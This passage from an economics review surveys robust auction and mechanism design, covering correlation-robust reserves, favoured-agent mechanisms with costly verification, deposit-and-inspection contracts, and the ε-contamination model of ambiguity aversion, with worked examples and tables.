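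B^ρ with ρ = −1 is the best case for a fully informed seller. One bidder always has a value of 1, so she earns 1 in every auction by setting a reserve of 1, and no distribution on this range could give her more. The nominal auction's share of the benchmark falls to 50% because the benchmark is at its maximum.

Measured by regret, the same distribution is a worst case for the nominal auction. The seller charges the high bidder 1/2 when she could have charged him 1, so her regret is 1/2 in every auction, and no pair of values makes it larger. More generally, her expected regret under B^ρ is (1−ρ)/4. At ρ = 0 this equals the 1/4 she expects under her own estimate, and at positive ρ it is smaller, so contamination with positive correlation lowers her expected regret. The severity of the test therefore depends on the measure as well as the distribution.

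### More than two bidders

Two bidders' values can be exact opposites, but three bidders' values cannot all be opposites of one another, because if the second and third are both opposite to the first, they are equal. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) gives a short proof of the general lower limit on correlation. If each of n values is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is n + n(n−1)ρ. A variance cannot be negative, so ρ must be at least −1/(n−1), which is −1/2 for three bidders and −1/9 for ten.

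When values are high or low with equal probability, as under B^ρ, *What Intraclass Covariance Structures Can Symmetric Bernoulli Random Variables Have?* (2022) shows that an even number of bidders can reach this limit if exactly half of them, chosen at random, have the high value. For an odd number n, the lowest possible correlation is −1/n, because if high values count as +1 and low ones as −1, their sum is never zero and its variance is at least 1. For three bidders, this raises the limit from −1/2 to −1/3. A test with many bidders can therefore include strong positive correlation between all of them but hardly any negative correlation, which hurt the nominal auction most in the two-bidder example.

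A single ρ also no longer determines the whole distribution. Suppose three bidders have values of 0 or 1, each equally likely, and every pair is independent, so the correlation between any two bidders is zero. If all three values are mutually independent, a second-price auction without a reserve earns 0.5 on average. If the number of 1s is always even, with none a quarter of the time and each possible pair a quarter of the time, the auction earns 0.75. If the number is always odd, it earns only 0.25, because three quarters of the time only one bidder has a value of 1 and pays nothing.

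Sellers often check for independence by looking at pairs of bidders. Gravin and Wang (2024), in *On Robustness to k-wise Independence of Optimal Bayesian Mechanisms*, describe an advertising platform with hundreds of bidders, few of whom take part in any one auction. Even if the platform knows each bidder's distribution and finds no correlation between any two, it has shown at most that the bidders are pairwise independent. Gravin and Wang prove that Myerson's optimal mechanism can then lose almost all its revenue. They construct n bidders with different regular distributions for whom the mechanism earns about n times as much under full independence as under pairwise independence. If every group of three bidders is independent, the mechanism always keeps at least a constant fraction of its revenue.

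A second-price auction with the same reserve for everyone is safer because it keeps a constant fraction of revenue under pairwise independence if each bidder's distribution is regular. When all bidders share one regular distribution, this auction with the right reserve is Myerson's optimal mechanism, and its revenue under independence is at most 2.63 times its revenue under pairwise independence. The danger thus comes from the optimal mechanism treating bidders with different distributions differently. This is reassuring for the simple auctions in this section, though a loss of up to 62% is still large.

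### Designing for every correlation

A seller can design her auction for all joint distributions that agree with her estimate of each bidder's marginal distribution, instead of testing a few values of ρ. *Correlation-robust auction design* (He and Li, 2022) ranks auctions by their revenue guarantee, the lowest expected revenue over all these joint distributions. The seller in this paper trusts her marginals because data on individual bidders are much easier to collect than joint data. Gravin and Wang note that with ten bidders and two possible values each, the joint distribution has 2^10 entries, and the marginals impose only 20 constraints on them. If bidders are anonymous, the seller may have no way to estimate the correlations.

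He and Li's main result for large auctions is that a second-price auction with no reserve is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its guarantee approaches the best possible one as the number of bidders grows. No auction can guarantee more than the average value of a single bidder, because all bidders might have the same value and nobody can be made to pay more than that. In the worst case for the auction without a reserve, one bidder has a value in the top 1/n of the distribution and all the others share a single lower value. The winner then pays only that lower value, so the high value adds nothing to revenue. With uniform values the guarantee is (n−1)/(2n), which is 75% of the average value for four bidders and 90% for ten.

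By contrast, a reserve of 1/2 earns only 3/8 when all bidders share the same uniformly distributed value, regardless of their number. If the values were independent, that reserve would make almost no difference in a large auction, since at least two bidders would nearly always have values above it. A seller with many bidders therefore gives up very little by dropping the reserve, and protects herself against a substantial loss.

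For small auctions, a reserve still helps. In the working-paper version, He and Li (2020) find that the best fixed reserve for n uniform bidders is 1/(n+1), which guarantees n/(2(n+1)). They also find that a random reserve has a higher guarantee. With two uniform bidders, the seller draws it evenly from the interval between 0 and 3/4. The final version proves that a random reserve gives the highest guarantee among all dominant-strategy mechanisms in which only the highest bidder can win. The following figures are for two uniform bidders:

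| Second-price auction with | Revenue if values are independent | Revenue guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Reserve 1/3 | 0.395 | 0.333 |
| Reserve 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.313 |
| Random reserve between 0 and 3/4 | 0.380 | 0.375 |

The random reserve loses about 9% of revenue under independence but guarantees almost the same revenue under any correlation. That is a modest loss to accept if the seller knows nothing about how the values are related.

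Zhang (2021), in *Correlation-Robust Optimal Auctions*, shows how randomisation can remove the effect of correlation on expected revenue. Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 1, and the seller draws the reserve uniformly from that range. Let v₁ be the higher value and v₂ the lower. If the reserve is below v₂, which happens with probability v₂, the winner pays v₂. If the reserve is between the two values, the winner pays the reserve. The average payment is v₂² + (v₁²−v₂²)/2, which equals (v₁²+v₂²)/2. Each bidder's value enters this sum separately, so expected revenue depends only on the marginals.

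For uniform bidders this is 1/3, less than the 3/8 that He and Li's narrower range guarantees, so complete insurance is not always the best policy. But Zhang proves that it is the best dominant-strategy mechanism for certain distributions with enough probability on the highest value, such as one with at least a quarter of its probability at 1 and the rest spread evenly below.

The worst correlation depends on the mechanism. For an auction with two bidders and no reserve, it is the most negative one possible, since the seller collects the lower value. *Correlation-Robust Analysis of Single Item Auction* (Bei, Gravin and colleagues, 2019) studies a seller who offers the item to one bidder after another, each at a price set in advance, and sells to the first who accepts. If the prices never rise, the worst case is the most positive correlation possible, because when one bidder refuses, later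 bidders are likely to have low values too. Testing only negative values of ρ would therefore make sequential prices look better than they are, and testing only positive values would do the same for the auction without a reserve.

Bei and colleagues' main result is that the right sequence of prices guarantees at least 1/4.78 of the best possible guarantee, even when the bidders' distributions differ. They choose prices so that each bidder is at least twice as likely to accept as the one before. Under the most positive correlation, everyone before a bidder has then refused in at least half of the cases in which he would accept, so each bidder contributes at least half of what he would pay if the seller had a separate item for him.

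When all bidders have the same distribution, sequential prices do much better, guaranteeing at least (n−1)/n of what the best second-price auction with a common fixed reserve guarantees. If there are at least as many bidders as possible values, the seller can offer every value as a price, from the highest down, and her guarantee is the best possible. Bei and colleagues also computed exactly optimal auctions for a few small examples and found no simple pattern, which helps explain why most researchers in this area look for simple auctions with good guarantees.

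How much protection a seller needs also depends on what she knows. *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026) considers a seller who knows the distribution of the highest value among the bidders. A single posted price then earns the same under any correlation, because it sells whenever the highest value reaches it. No truthful auction has a better guarantee, since all the other bidders might have a value of zero. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) includes a seller who knows only the average of the second-highest value. A second-price auction without a reserve earns exactly that amount on average. *Distributional Robustness* (2022) makes the opposite assumption to He and Li's, allowing the least favourable distribution of values but requiring the bidders to remain independent.

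A contamination test with B^ρ changes both the marginals and the correlation, and ε limits both changes. With Wang and colleagues' estimate and ε = 0.1, the correlation must stay between -0.36 and 0.36. He and Li keep the marginals fixed but allow any dependence, including forms that a correlation coefficient does not capture. For the reserve of 1/2, one worst case has two uniform values that are either both below 1/2 and equal, or both above 1/2 and sum to 3/2. The correlation is then 0.75 and revenue is 0.313, while a correlation of 1 gives a higher revenue of 0.375.

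The two approaches can move the optimal reserve price in opposite directions. In the contaminated auction with ε = 0.2 and ρ = −1, the seller should raise her reserve from 1/2 to 0.60, because B^ρ adds bidders who will pay any price up to 1. If she trusts her marginals but knows nothing about the correlation, she should lower it to 1/3, because both bidders' values may fall below a high reserve at the same time.

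## How did verification and inspection mechanisms perform under contamination?

Researchers have run contamination tests on two kinds of mechanism that let the designer learn a recipient's true value, which the seller never learns in the auctions discussed so far. The designer either pays for a check when she hands over the good or waits to see how much the recipient benefits from it.

### Allocation with costly checks

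Suppose a university rector has money for one new professorship, and several departments want it. She cannot sell it, and each department knows better than she does how much the university would gain from giving it the post. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022) study problems of this kind in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*. A designer allocates a good that every agent wants, and an agent's type is the value he would create for her if he got it. Every agent would exaggerate his type if nobody checked. The designer can always check a type accurately, at a known cost, and she takes the good back from anyone who lied.

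The designer of a favoured-agent mechanism chooses a favoured agent and a threshold. An agent's net value is his reported type minus the cost of checking it. If every other agent's net value is below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the good unchecked. Otherwise the designer gives the good to the agent with the highest net value, who may be the favoured agent, and checks him.

No agent gains by lying. An agent who would win by telling the truth wins with certainty, and one who would lose can win only by exaggerating, which triggers a check. The favoured agent cannot avoid a check by lying, because only the other agents' reports count towards the threshold.

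Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman proved in 2014 that such a mechanism is optimal if the types are independent and the designer knows their distributions. For each agent i, with type tᵢ and checking cost cᵢ, the best threshold ν solves

E[tᵢ] = E[max(tᵢ − cᵢ, ν)].

The left side is what the designer gets on average from giving agent i the good without checking. The right side is what she gets from the checking branch when the best net value among the other agents is ν. She calculates a threshold for each agent and favours the agent with the highest one.

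### Three ambiguity sets

Bayrak and colleagues replace the known distributions with three ambiguity sets. The largest contains every distribution on given ranges of types. The next also requires each agent's mean type to lie between stated bounds, and the smallest adds that the types are independent. An example with two departments, A and B, shows how the designer's information changes the mechanism. A's type is between 1 and 6 and B's is between 0 and 10, with a mean of 4 to 5 for A and 3 to 7 for B. A check costs 2. The rector favours A in all three cases, but with different thresholds:

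| What the rector knows | Threshold | Guaranteed average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 1 | 1 |
| Ranges and bounds on means | 6 | 4 |
| Ranges, bounds on means, and independence | 4 | 4 |

If she knows only the ranges, both types might be at their lowest, so no mechanism guarantees more than 1. Once she knows that A's mean is at least 4, she can guarantee 4 by always giving A the post.

With a threshold of 6, the rector ignores B unless B's type is at least 8. This caution protects her if B's report is high exactly when A's type is high too. Suppose the types are 6 for A and 7.5 for B half the time, and 2 for A and 0 for B otherwise. With a threshold of 4, the rector checks B in the first case and gets 5.5, although A would have given her 6 without a check. Her average is then (5.5 + 2)/2 = 3.75, which is less than the 4 she would get by always choosing A. If the types are independent,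 B's report carries no information about A, so A is still worth 4 on average in the least favourable case, and the rector can safely check B whenever B's net value is above 4.

Independence does not raise the guarantee, since the types could simply always be 4 and 3. It does change which mechanisms are sensible.

### Mechanisms with the same guarantee

Many mechanisms share the best guarantee, and some of them are wasteful. For example, a rector who knows only the ranges could add a needless check of A when A reports 6 and B reports 0. The check would lower her payoff in that case from 6 to 4, but the guarantee would remain 1, so the mechanism would still be robustly optimal.

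Bayrak and colleagues therefore look for Pareto robustly optimal mechanisms. A mechanism qualifies if it has the best guarantee and no other mechanism does at least as well under every distribution in the ambiguity set and better under at least one. A mechanism that includes the pointless check does not qualify. Each of the three mechanisms in the table is Pareto robustly optimal for its own ambiguity set.

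The proof for the range-only case relies heavily on the truthfulness condition. Suppose a rival mechanism does at least as well as the threshold of 1 for every pair of types.

1. If A's type is 6 and B's is at most 3, the original mechanism gets 6 without a check. Nothing can beat that, so the rival must also give A the post unchecked.
2. If A's type is lower and B's is still at most 3, the rival must still choose A, who could otherwise claim to be worth 6. The rector gets A's type at best, which is what she had before.
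3. If A's type is 1 and B's is above 3, the rival must check B whenever B wins. Otherwise B would exaggerate when its type is 3 or less, where the previous step has it losing. The best possible payoff is B's type minus 2, again the same as before.
4. For the remaining pairs, the same reasoning forces a check on whichever department wins, so the rival cannot gain there either.

The proofs for the other two sets are longer versions of this argument. In the example, no favoured-agent mechanism is Pareto robustly optimal for both sets with bounds on means. A threshold below 6 loses the guarantee if types can be correlated, and a threshold of 6 or more is dominated by a threshold of 5 if they are independent. The rector therefore has to decide whether to assume that types are independent. Bayrak and colleagues doubt that this assumption is usually justified. They mention venture capitalists, whose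 candidate companies often depend on the same trends, as when the COVID-19 pandemic led to a wave of supply-chain start-ups.

### The test with two agents

In the experiment, agent 1's type is between 0.2 and 2 and agent 2's is between 0 and 1.5. Checking agent 1 costs 0.1 and checking agent 2 costs 0.4. The robust designer knows that agent 1's mean type is between 0.75 and 1.25 and agent 2's is between 0.5 and 1.

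The estimated distribution is a pair of independent normal distributions centred on 1 and 0.75, cut off at the ends of the ranges. Their variances before the cut are 2 and 1.5, so wide that what remains is almost flat. Bayrak and colleagues mix it with three contaminants, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1 around its centres:

- types near the lowest permitted means, 0.75 and 0.5, which is a blurred version of the worst case for a designer who knows the bounds on means
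- types near the highest permitted means, 1.25 and 1, a blurred version of the best case
- types near the two lowest values half the time and near the two highest values otherwise, so that the agents are almost perfectly correlated

All three robust mechanisms favour agent 1. The range-based mechanism has a threshold of 0.2, so the designer starts checking when agent 2's type exceeds 0.6. The independence-based mechanism has a threshold of 0.75, so checking starts when agent 2's type exceeds 1.15. The mean-based mechanism, which allows for correlation, has a threshold of 2. Agent 2's net value never exceeds 1.1, so under this mechanism agent 1 always gets the good without being checked.

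Bayrak and colleagues first compare each mechanism's worst payoff over all pairs of types. The nominal mechanism can earn 0 because it favours agent 2, who may be worth nothing and still get the good without a check. Each robust mechanism earns at least 0.2. If both types stay within the bounds on the means, the nominal mechanism earns at least 0.5, the range-based robust mechanism at least 0.65 and the other two at least 0.75.

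For average payoffs, the published parameters are enough to recalculate what each mechanism earns under each distribution on its own:

| Mechanism | Estimate | Near low means | Near high means | Near the two corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1.11 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Range-based | 1.09 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Mean-based | 1.09 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Independence-based | 1.11 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

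Payoffs at other contamination levels lie on straight lines between these figures. Bayrak and colleagues report that the mean-based and independence-based mechanisms beat the nominal one even at small contamination levels, but they break even with it at very different levels. The independence-based mechanism loses only about 0.1% of the payoff when the estimate is right, and it breaks even at about 1% contamination. The mean-based mechanism loses about 2% and breaks even at 14% to 19%. The range-based mechanism is never much worse than the nominal one, but under the contaminant near the high means it has no advantage to offset its small loss under the estimate.

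### Why the independence-based mechanism weakens

Bayrak and colleagues find that when the contaminating distribution is the correlated one, the independence-based mechanism deteriorates beyond a contamination level of about 0.25 and falls behind the mean-based mechanism because of an unnecessary check.

Under the estimated distribution, a high report from agent 2 is useful because when his type is above 1.15, agent 1's is often lower, and the designer gains on average by comparing the two. This makes the independence-based mechanism worth about 0.023 more than the mean-based one.

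Under the correlated contaminant, agent 2 has a high type only when agent 1 does too. When their types are near 2 and 1.5, the designer sees agent 2's high report, checks, and still chooses agent 1. She has paid 0.1 to confirm what the mean-based mechanism assumes. This happens in half of the contaminated cases, so the average loss is 0.05. Once contamination reaches roughly 0.3, the loss outweighs the gain, close to where Bayrak and colleagues see the decline. Even under full contamination, the independence-based mechanism earns about 95% of the benchmark, compared with 86% for the nominal mechanism.

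### A nearly tied choice

The nominal mechanism performs poorly mostly because it favours agent 2, a choice that rests on a very small difference between the two agents' thresholds. Bayrak and colleagues put the types on a grid in steps of 0.05 to solve the problem by linear programming. On this grid, the threshold equation gives 0.694 for agent 2 and 0.692 for agent 1, so the nominal designer favours agent 2. For the original continuous estimate, it gives 0.700 for agent 2 and 0.708 for agent 1, so she should favour agent 1.

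If agent 1 were favoured, the nominal mechanism would start checking when agent 2's type exceeded about 1.11, almost the same threshold as in the independence-based mechanism. Its worst payoffs would be 0.2 and 0.75 instead of 0 and 0.5, and its payoff under all three contaminants would be nearly as high as the independence-based mechanism's. Most of the measured benefit of robustness therefore depends on how the type space is rounded.

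That weakens the experiment as evidence that nominal mechanisms are fragile in general, but it is a decent argument for using the guarantee as a tie-breaker. A designer who finds two agents almost equally good under her estimate can favour the one with the better worst case and lose almost nothing.

### Deposits and rewards

In the second study, the seller can again charge for the good, and she later observes its value to the buyer at no cost. For instance, a franchising company can track a franchisee's sales by connecting his computer systems to its own. Alaei, Belloni and colleagues (2024) worked out the best mechanism for a known distribution in *Optimal Auction Design with Deferred Inspection and Reward*. The buyer reports his value and pays that amount as a deposit. The seller then allocates the good with a probability that depends on the report. Once she sees the true value, she returns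 part of the deposit as a reward if the report was honest, and keeps all of it if not. She cannot impose any further penalty.

In an ordinary sale, a buyer who understates his value pays what an honest buyer with that lower value would pay. Here he forfeits the entire value he reported. This makes understating more expensive, so the seller can charge buyers with high values more before they would rather understate. If values are uniform on [0,1], her expected revenue rises from 0.25 under the best posted price to 0.381.

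Under the best allocation rule, the probability of getting the good is a concave function of the buyer's value. It rises quickly among buyers with low values and then levels off at 1, whereas under a posted price it jumps from 0 to 1 at that price.

### Linear and maximal payments

Bayrak and Bichler assume that the seller knows only the range of values and bounds on their mean, rather than the full distribution. Only the lower bound, μ, affects worst-case revenue. If μ is at least 0.315, the best guarantee is μ/(2−μ), which is 1/3 when μ is 1/2.

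A distribution with two values shows why she cannot guarantee more. Let the value be 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which gives a mean of 1/2. Suppose the seller gives the good to the low buyer with probability x, so that he pays at most x/3. The high buyer could report 1/3, lose that deposit and still get the good with probability x, for a gain of x − 1/3. If x is above 1/3, the seller must leave him at least that much. Her revenue is then at most

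(3/4)(x/3) + (1/4)(1 − x + 1/3) = 1/3,

whatever x is. If x is below 1/3, the high buyer pays 1 at most and the total is lower still.

Bayrak and Bichler reach this guarantee for every distribution with a mean of at least 1/2 by combining a concave allocation rule with a net payment of (8v − 1)/9 from a buyer with value v. Because the payment is linear in v, its average depends only on the mean value. Any distribution with a mean of 1/2 gives the seller exactly 1/3, so an adversary who can change only the distribution's shape cannot reduce her revenue. A posted price of 1/3 earns only 1/6 if half the buyers have value 0 and half have value 1.

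The linear rule leaves money on the table. It even pays buyers with values below 1/8 to take part. Bayrak and Bichler's second mechanism keeps the same allocation rule but charges each buyer the most that he will pay without lying or staying away:

| Buyer's value | Probability of getting the good | Linear payment | Maximal payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | −0.022 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
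| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.333 | 0.361 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.685 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.778 | 0.778 |

With uniform values, the maximal payments average 0.372 and the linear ones 0.333. The maximal payments raise more revenue but are more complex, since a buyer has to solve a small optimisation problem to see that honesty is in his interest. Bayrak and Bichler first released the study in June 2025 and revised it under a new title in January 2026. *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (Bayrak and Bichler, 2025) now describes the version with maximal payments as Pareto robustly optimal, a standard the favoured-agent mechanisms also meet.

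A similar rule minimises maximum regret when the seller knows only the range of values. Her net payment from a buyer with value v is v − 0.172, so her regret is 0.172 for every value. Without inspection, the lowest possible maximum regret is 1/e, or about 0.368.

### Contamination with the same mean

Bayrak and Bichler test the mechanisms using a uniform estimate on 100 equally spaced values, which they contaminate with the two-valued distribution above. Both distributions have a mean of 1/2, and the robust mechanisms are designed for that mean. The nominal mechanism comes from applying Alaei and colleagues' method to the uniform distribution.

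In the June 2025 version, the mechanism with maximal payments earns more than the nominal one once contamination exceeds 0.324, and the mechanism with linear payments does so above 0.716. These two levels are consistent with the revenue figures. Under the uniform estimate, the maximal payments earn 0.009 less than the nominal mechanism, so a break-even level of 0.324 implies that they earn about 0.019 more under the contaminant. The linear payments earn the same as the maximal ones under the contaminant, because the two rules charge identical amounts at values of 1/3 and 1. But they lose 0.047 under the estimate, so their break-even level should be about 0.71, which agrees with the reported 0.716 apart from rounding and the grid. The 2026 revision keeps the concave allocation rule and both payment rules.

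By the same calculation, the nominal mechanism earns about 0.314 when every buyer comes from the contaminant, which is 94% of the best possible 1/3. Posting the nominal price of 1/2 would earn only 1/8 from these buyers, because three quarters of them would refuse. The deposit mechanism has no such cut-off, so moving a mass of buyers to slightly lower values reduces revenue gradually. Much of the protection comes from the inspection itself, and the robust design adds a few per cent.

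Bayrak and Bichler could not extend the solution to several buyers. In a numerical example with two buyers, 50 possible values each and a lower bound of 1/2 on both means, linear payments guarantee 0.480, compared with 0.495 for the best mechanism they found. In that mechanism, one buyer's payment can rise with the other's value even though the first buyer's chance of getting the good falls. In the revision, they add that the worst case with several agents may involve correlated types, which a test with one buyer cannot include.

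### What the two tests vary

The inspection test changes only the shape of one buyer's distribution, keeping the mean and range fixed. The linear mechanism therefore earns 1/3 at every contamination level, and the gap between its revenue and the nominal mechanism's changes only because the nominal mechanism's revenue falls. The contaminant is also the exact worst case for the ambiguity set, so the robust mechanisms are certain to be optimal at full contamination.

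The verification test uses a wider range of contaminants. One lowers the means, one raises them, and the third leaves them roughly in place but links the agents' types. Including a blurred best case makes the comparison fairer, because a mechanism designed for bad conditions has no obvious advantage there. The mean-based mechanism still does better, because when the means are high it avoids the cost of a check that the nominal designer always carries out.

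In both tests, the robust designer's assumed ranges and bounds on means remain correct at every contamination level, while the nominal designer's estimate becomes less accurate as contamination rises. Independence is the only assumption of a robust mechanism that fails badly. It does so under the correlated contaminant, where the mechanism that relies on it loses its lead.

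## What if the contaminating distribution is unknown?

A contamination test requires the tester to choose a particular contaminating distribution, B, but a seller who doubts her estimate rarely knows which buyers she failed to model. She can instead keep the contamination level, ε, let B be any distribution, and calculate how far her expected revenue could fall.

### The contamination set

The contamination set of F at level ε contains every distribution of the form

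(1−ε)F + εQ,

where Q is any distribution on the possible types. With several bidders, Q is a joint distribution, so the set covers every correlation between contaminated values and nobody has to choose ρ.

The same set has a description that leaves out Q. A distribution P belongs to it exactly when

P(A) ≥ (1−ε)F(A) for every event A.

Every mixture satisfies this inequality, because Q(A) cannot be negative. For the converse, take any P that satisfies it, suppose ε is above zero, and define

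Q(A) = [P(A) − (1−ε)F(A)]/ε.

This is never negative, and for the whole set of types it equals [1 − (1−ε)]/ε = 1. So Q is a probability distribution, and P is the mixture of F and Q.

If the estimate is uniform on [0,1] and ε = 0.1, every event keeps at least 90% of its estimated probability. The chance that the buyer's value is at least 1/2 can therefore be anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The chance that it is exactly 0.49, which is zero under the estimate, can be as high as 0.1. Contamination can lower the estimated density by at most 10% at any point, but it can move all the probability it removes to a single value. For this reason, Baik and Hwang (2022), in *Revenue Comparisons of Auctions with Ambiguity Averse Sellers*, present the contamination set as a limiting case of sets that bound the ratio of the true density to the estimated one from below and above. Removing the upper bound gives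 the contamination set.

### The worst-case payoff

Let u(v) be what a mechanism earns when the bidders' values are v. Under a mixture it earns (1−ε)E_F[u] + εE_Q[u] on average, where E_F and E_Q are averages under F and Q. The second average cannot be lower than the lowest value of u, and it reaches that value, or comes as close as one likes, when Q puts all its probability where the mechanism does worst. The worst-case payoff over the whole set is therefore

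(1−ε)E_F[u] + ε min u.

To calculate her worst-case revenue, the seller needs only the average payoff under her estimate and the lowest possible payoff. A price of 1/2 earns nothing from a buyer who refuses it, so its worst-case revenue under the uniform estimate is (1−ε)/4, or 0.225 at 10% contamination. The B with all its mass at 0.49 already gave this revenue, while the B with half its mass at 0 and half at 1 left revenue at 0.25.

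Replacing the minimum with the maximum gives the highest possible expected revenue, here 0.275. Such calculations belong to robust Bayesian analysis, in which a statistician varies the prior distribution over a set and reports how much the conclusion changes. James Berger reviewed the use of contamination sets in this field in 1994. *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion* (Kopylov, 2009) explains that statisticians treat ε as the amount of error they think possible in the prior.

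### From a guessed prior to a set of axioms

The formula is a compromise between two older rules. One maximises average performance under a guessed distribution, and the other ignores the guess and maximises worst-case performance. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed first finding the smallest maximum risk that any procedure can achieve, where risk means expected loss. Their method then minimises average risk under the guess, while allowing the maximum risk to exceed that figure by at most a fixed amount.

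Choosing ε in the weighted sum is another way of choosing how bad a worst case to tolerate. Suppose a mechanism maximises (1−ε)E_F[u] + ε min u for some ε below 1. Any mechanism with a higher average must then do worse in the worst case, since otherwise its weighted sum would be higher too. Kopylov credits Hodges and Lehmann with the contamination set itself.

Daniel Ellsberg also arrived at the weighted sum in 1961, while trying to explain how people bet. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes such choices as violating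 the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's beliefs.

Ellsberg suggested that people mix their best estimate with the least favourable possibility, with weights that depend on how much confidence they have in the estimate. If the best estimate is that each colour has a chance of 1/3, and a bet pays 1 if it wins, the four bets have these values:

| Winning colours | Estimated chance | Lowest possible chance | Value of the bet |
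|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 1/3 | 0 | (1−ε)/3 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or green | 2/3 | 1/3 | (2−ε)/3 |

Any ε above zero produces both of the usual choices, but only because the bettor knows that a third of the balls are red, which restricts Q. If Q could be any distribution, each of the four bets might be certain to lose, so the value of each would be 1−ε times its estimated chance of winning. The bettor would then rank the bets as if she had no doubts. Something very similar happens to a seller whose buyers may value the good at zero.

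Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the worst-case approach a general foundation in 1989. In their model, maxmin expected utility, a person has a set of priors and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. They derived the model from axioms about choices, the most important of which are certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty independence means that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which one the person prefers. Uncertainty aversion means that if a person likes one option at least as much as another, she likes any mixture of the two at least as much as the second. In Ellsberg's urn, suppose a coin toss after the draw decides whether blue or green wins. The bettor then wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so this bet is worth 1/3, while a bet on either colour alone is worth (1−ε)/3.

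Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow any closed and convex set of priors. *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) gives axioms that lead specifically to the contamination set. They imply that every option is as good as a lottery that yields the option's worst outcome with probability ε and some sure outcome otherwise. For the uniform seller who charges 1/2, the worst outcome is 0 and the sure outcome is 0.25. The axioms also require these sure outcomes to obey the rules of ordinary expected utility, whatever the worst outcomes are. So the decision-maker puts weight ε on the worst outcome and otherwise maximises expected utility as usual. When ε = 0, the axioms reduce to Anscombe and Aumann's (1963) standard axioms for expected utility.

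Nishimura and Ozaki's axioms mention ε, so an observer has to know a person's ε before checking whether her choices satisfy them. Kopylov derives ε from behaviour, using one ranking of what a person chooses when she has to decide at once and another of what she is willing to choose at once even though she could wait for more information. In Ellsberg's urn, she would rather wait to learn the contents before choosing between red and green, but would agree immediately to bet on "blue or green" instead of red. Her willingness to commit reveals which distributions she considers possible, and her forced choices reveal ε. If she thinks a bet on blue is as good as a lottery with a known 25% chance of winning, then (1−ε)/3 = 1/4, so ε = 1/4. Kopylov cites a 1964 experiment by Becker and Brownson that put the average weight on the least favourable possibility at 0.768, but later experiments had mixed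 results.

The full contamination set, with no restriction on Q, describes someone who would postpone every choice unless one option is at least as good in all circumstances. Such a seller would never commit early to one of two prices within the range of buyers' values, because the lower price earns more from buyers whose values lie between the two, and the higher price earns more from buyers who would pay either.

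New information can also make the seller doubt her estimate more. Suppose her estimate F is uniform on [0, 1], ε = 0.1, and she learns that the buyer's value is below 1/2. This rules out half of the buyers from F but perhaps none of those from Q, so the contamination level may now be as high as 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or 18%. *Sequential ε-Contamination with Learning* (Kato, Nishimura and Ozaki, 2019) extends the model to a series of decisions, allowing learning while keeping later choices consistent with earlier plans.

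### Guarantee or psychology

The usual objection to maxmin is that it is too pessimistic, since there is little reason to expect unmodelled buyers to gather at exactly the value that hurts a particular mechanism most. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, point out that maxmin also gives the designer no way to express more confidence in some distributions in the set than in others. The contamination formula reduces the pessimism by keeping a weight of 1−ε on the estimate, but it still puts the remaining ε entirely on the worst outcome.

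Carroll (2018) replies in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* that the criterion can be read as a description of how a designer thinks, but also as a formal statement that a mechanism guarantees a certain payoff on very little information. The second reading doesn't require anyone to believe that the worst case is likely, and the guarantee may explain why a mechanism is popular even if none of its users has ever calculated a worst case. This is a good reason to report a lower bound, since 0.225 is useful to know however cautious the seller is. It is a weaker reason to choose the mechanism with the highest lower bound, because the seller may give up a lot of revenue in likely cases to gain a little in an unlikely one. Carroll also doubts that models of an unknown distribution always teach economists something that an ordinary probabilistic model would not.

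### When every value may be zero

Under the contamination formula, a seller who wants revenue often has no reason to change the mechanism. The nominal mechanism has the highest worst-case revenue for every ε below 1 if all the bidders' values can be zero at the same time and participation is voluntary at every combination of values.

The proof starts with the case in which every bidder's value is zero. A bidder with a value of zero gains nothing from the item, so he will take part only if he pays nothing. The seller's total revenue in this case is therefore at most zero, whatever mechanism M she uses, and min u is at most zero. It follows that

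worst-case revenue of M ≤ (1−ε) × (revenue of M under F) ≤ (1−ε) × (revenue of the nominal mechanism under F).

A nominal mechanism such as the second-price auction with a reserve never pays bidders, so its lowest revenue is zero and its worst-case revenue equals the last expression. No mechanism has a higher worst-case revenue. Any mechanism that matches it must earn as much under F, so it is also optimal for F.

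A seller with a uniform estimate should therefore still charge 1/2, even if she thinks there is a 90% chance that the estimate is completely wrong. Bergemann and Schlag's random price never beats the nominal price here, although it did above 43% contamination when B was half 0 and half 1. Both prices earn nothing from a buyer with a value of zero, so only revenue under the estimate matters, and the nominal price maximizes that by definition.

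The result depends on the participation condition. If bidders trust F and agree to take part whenever they expect to break even on average, the seller can insure herself completely. Take two bidders with independent uniform values. In the optimal auction, a bidder with value v expects to pay T(v), which is v²/2 + 1/8 if v is at least 1/2 and zero otherwise. Suppose the seller allocates the item as before but charges each bidder

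T(his value) − T(his rival's value) + 5/24.

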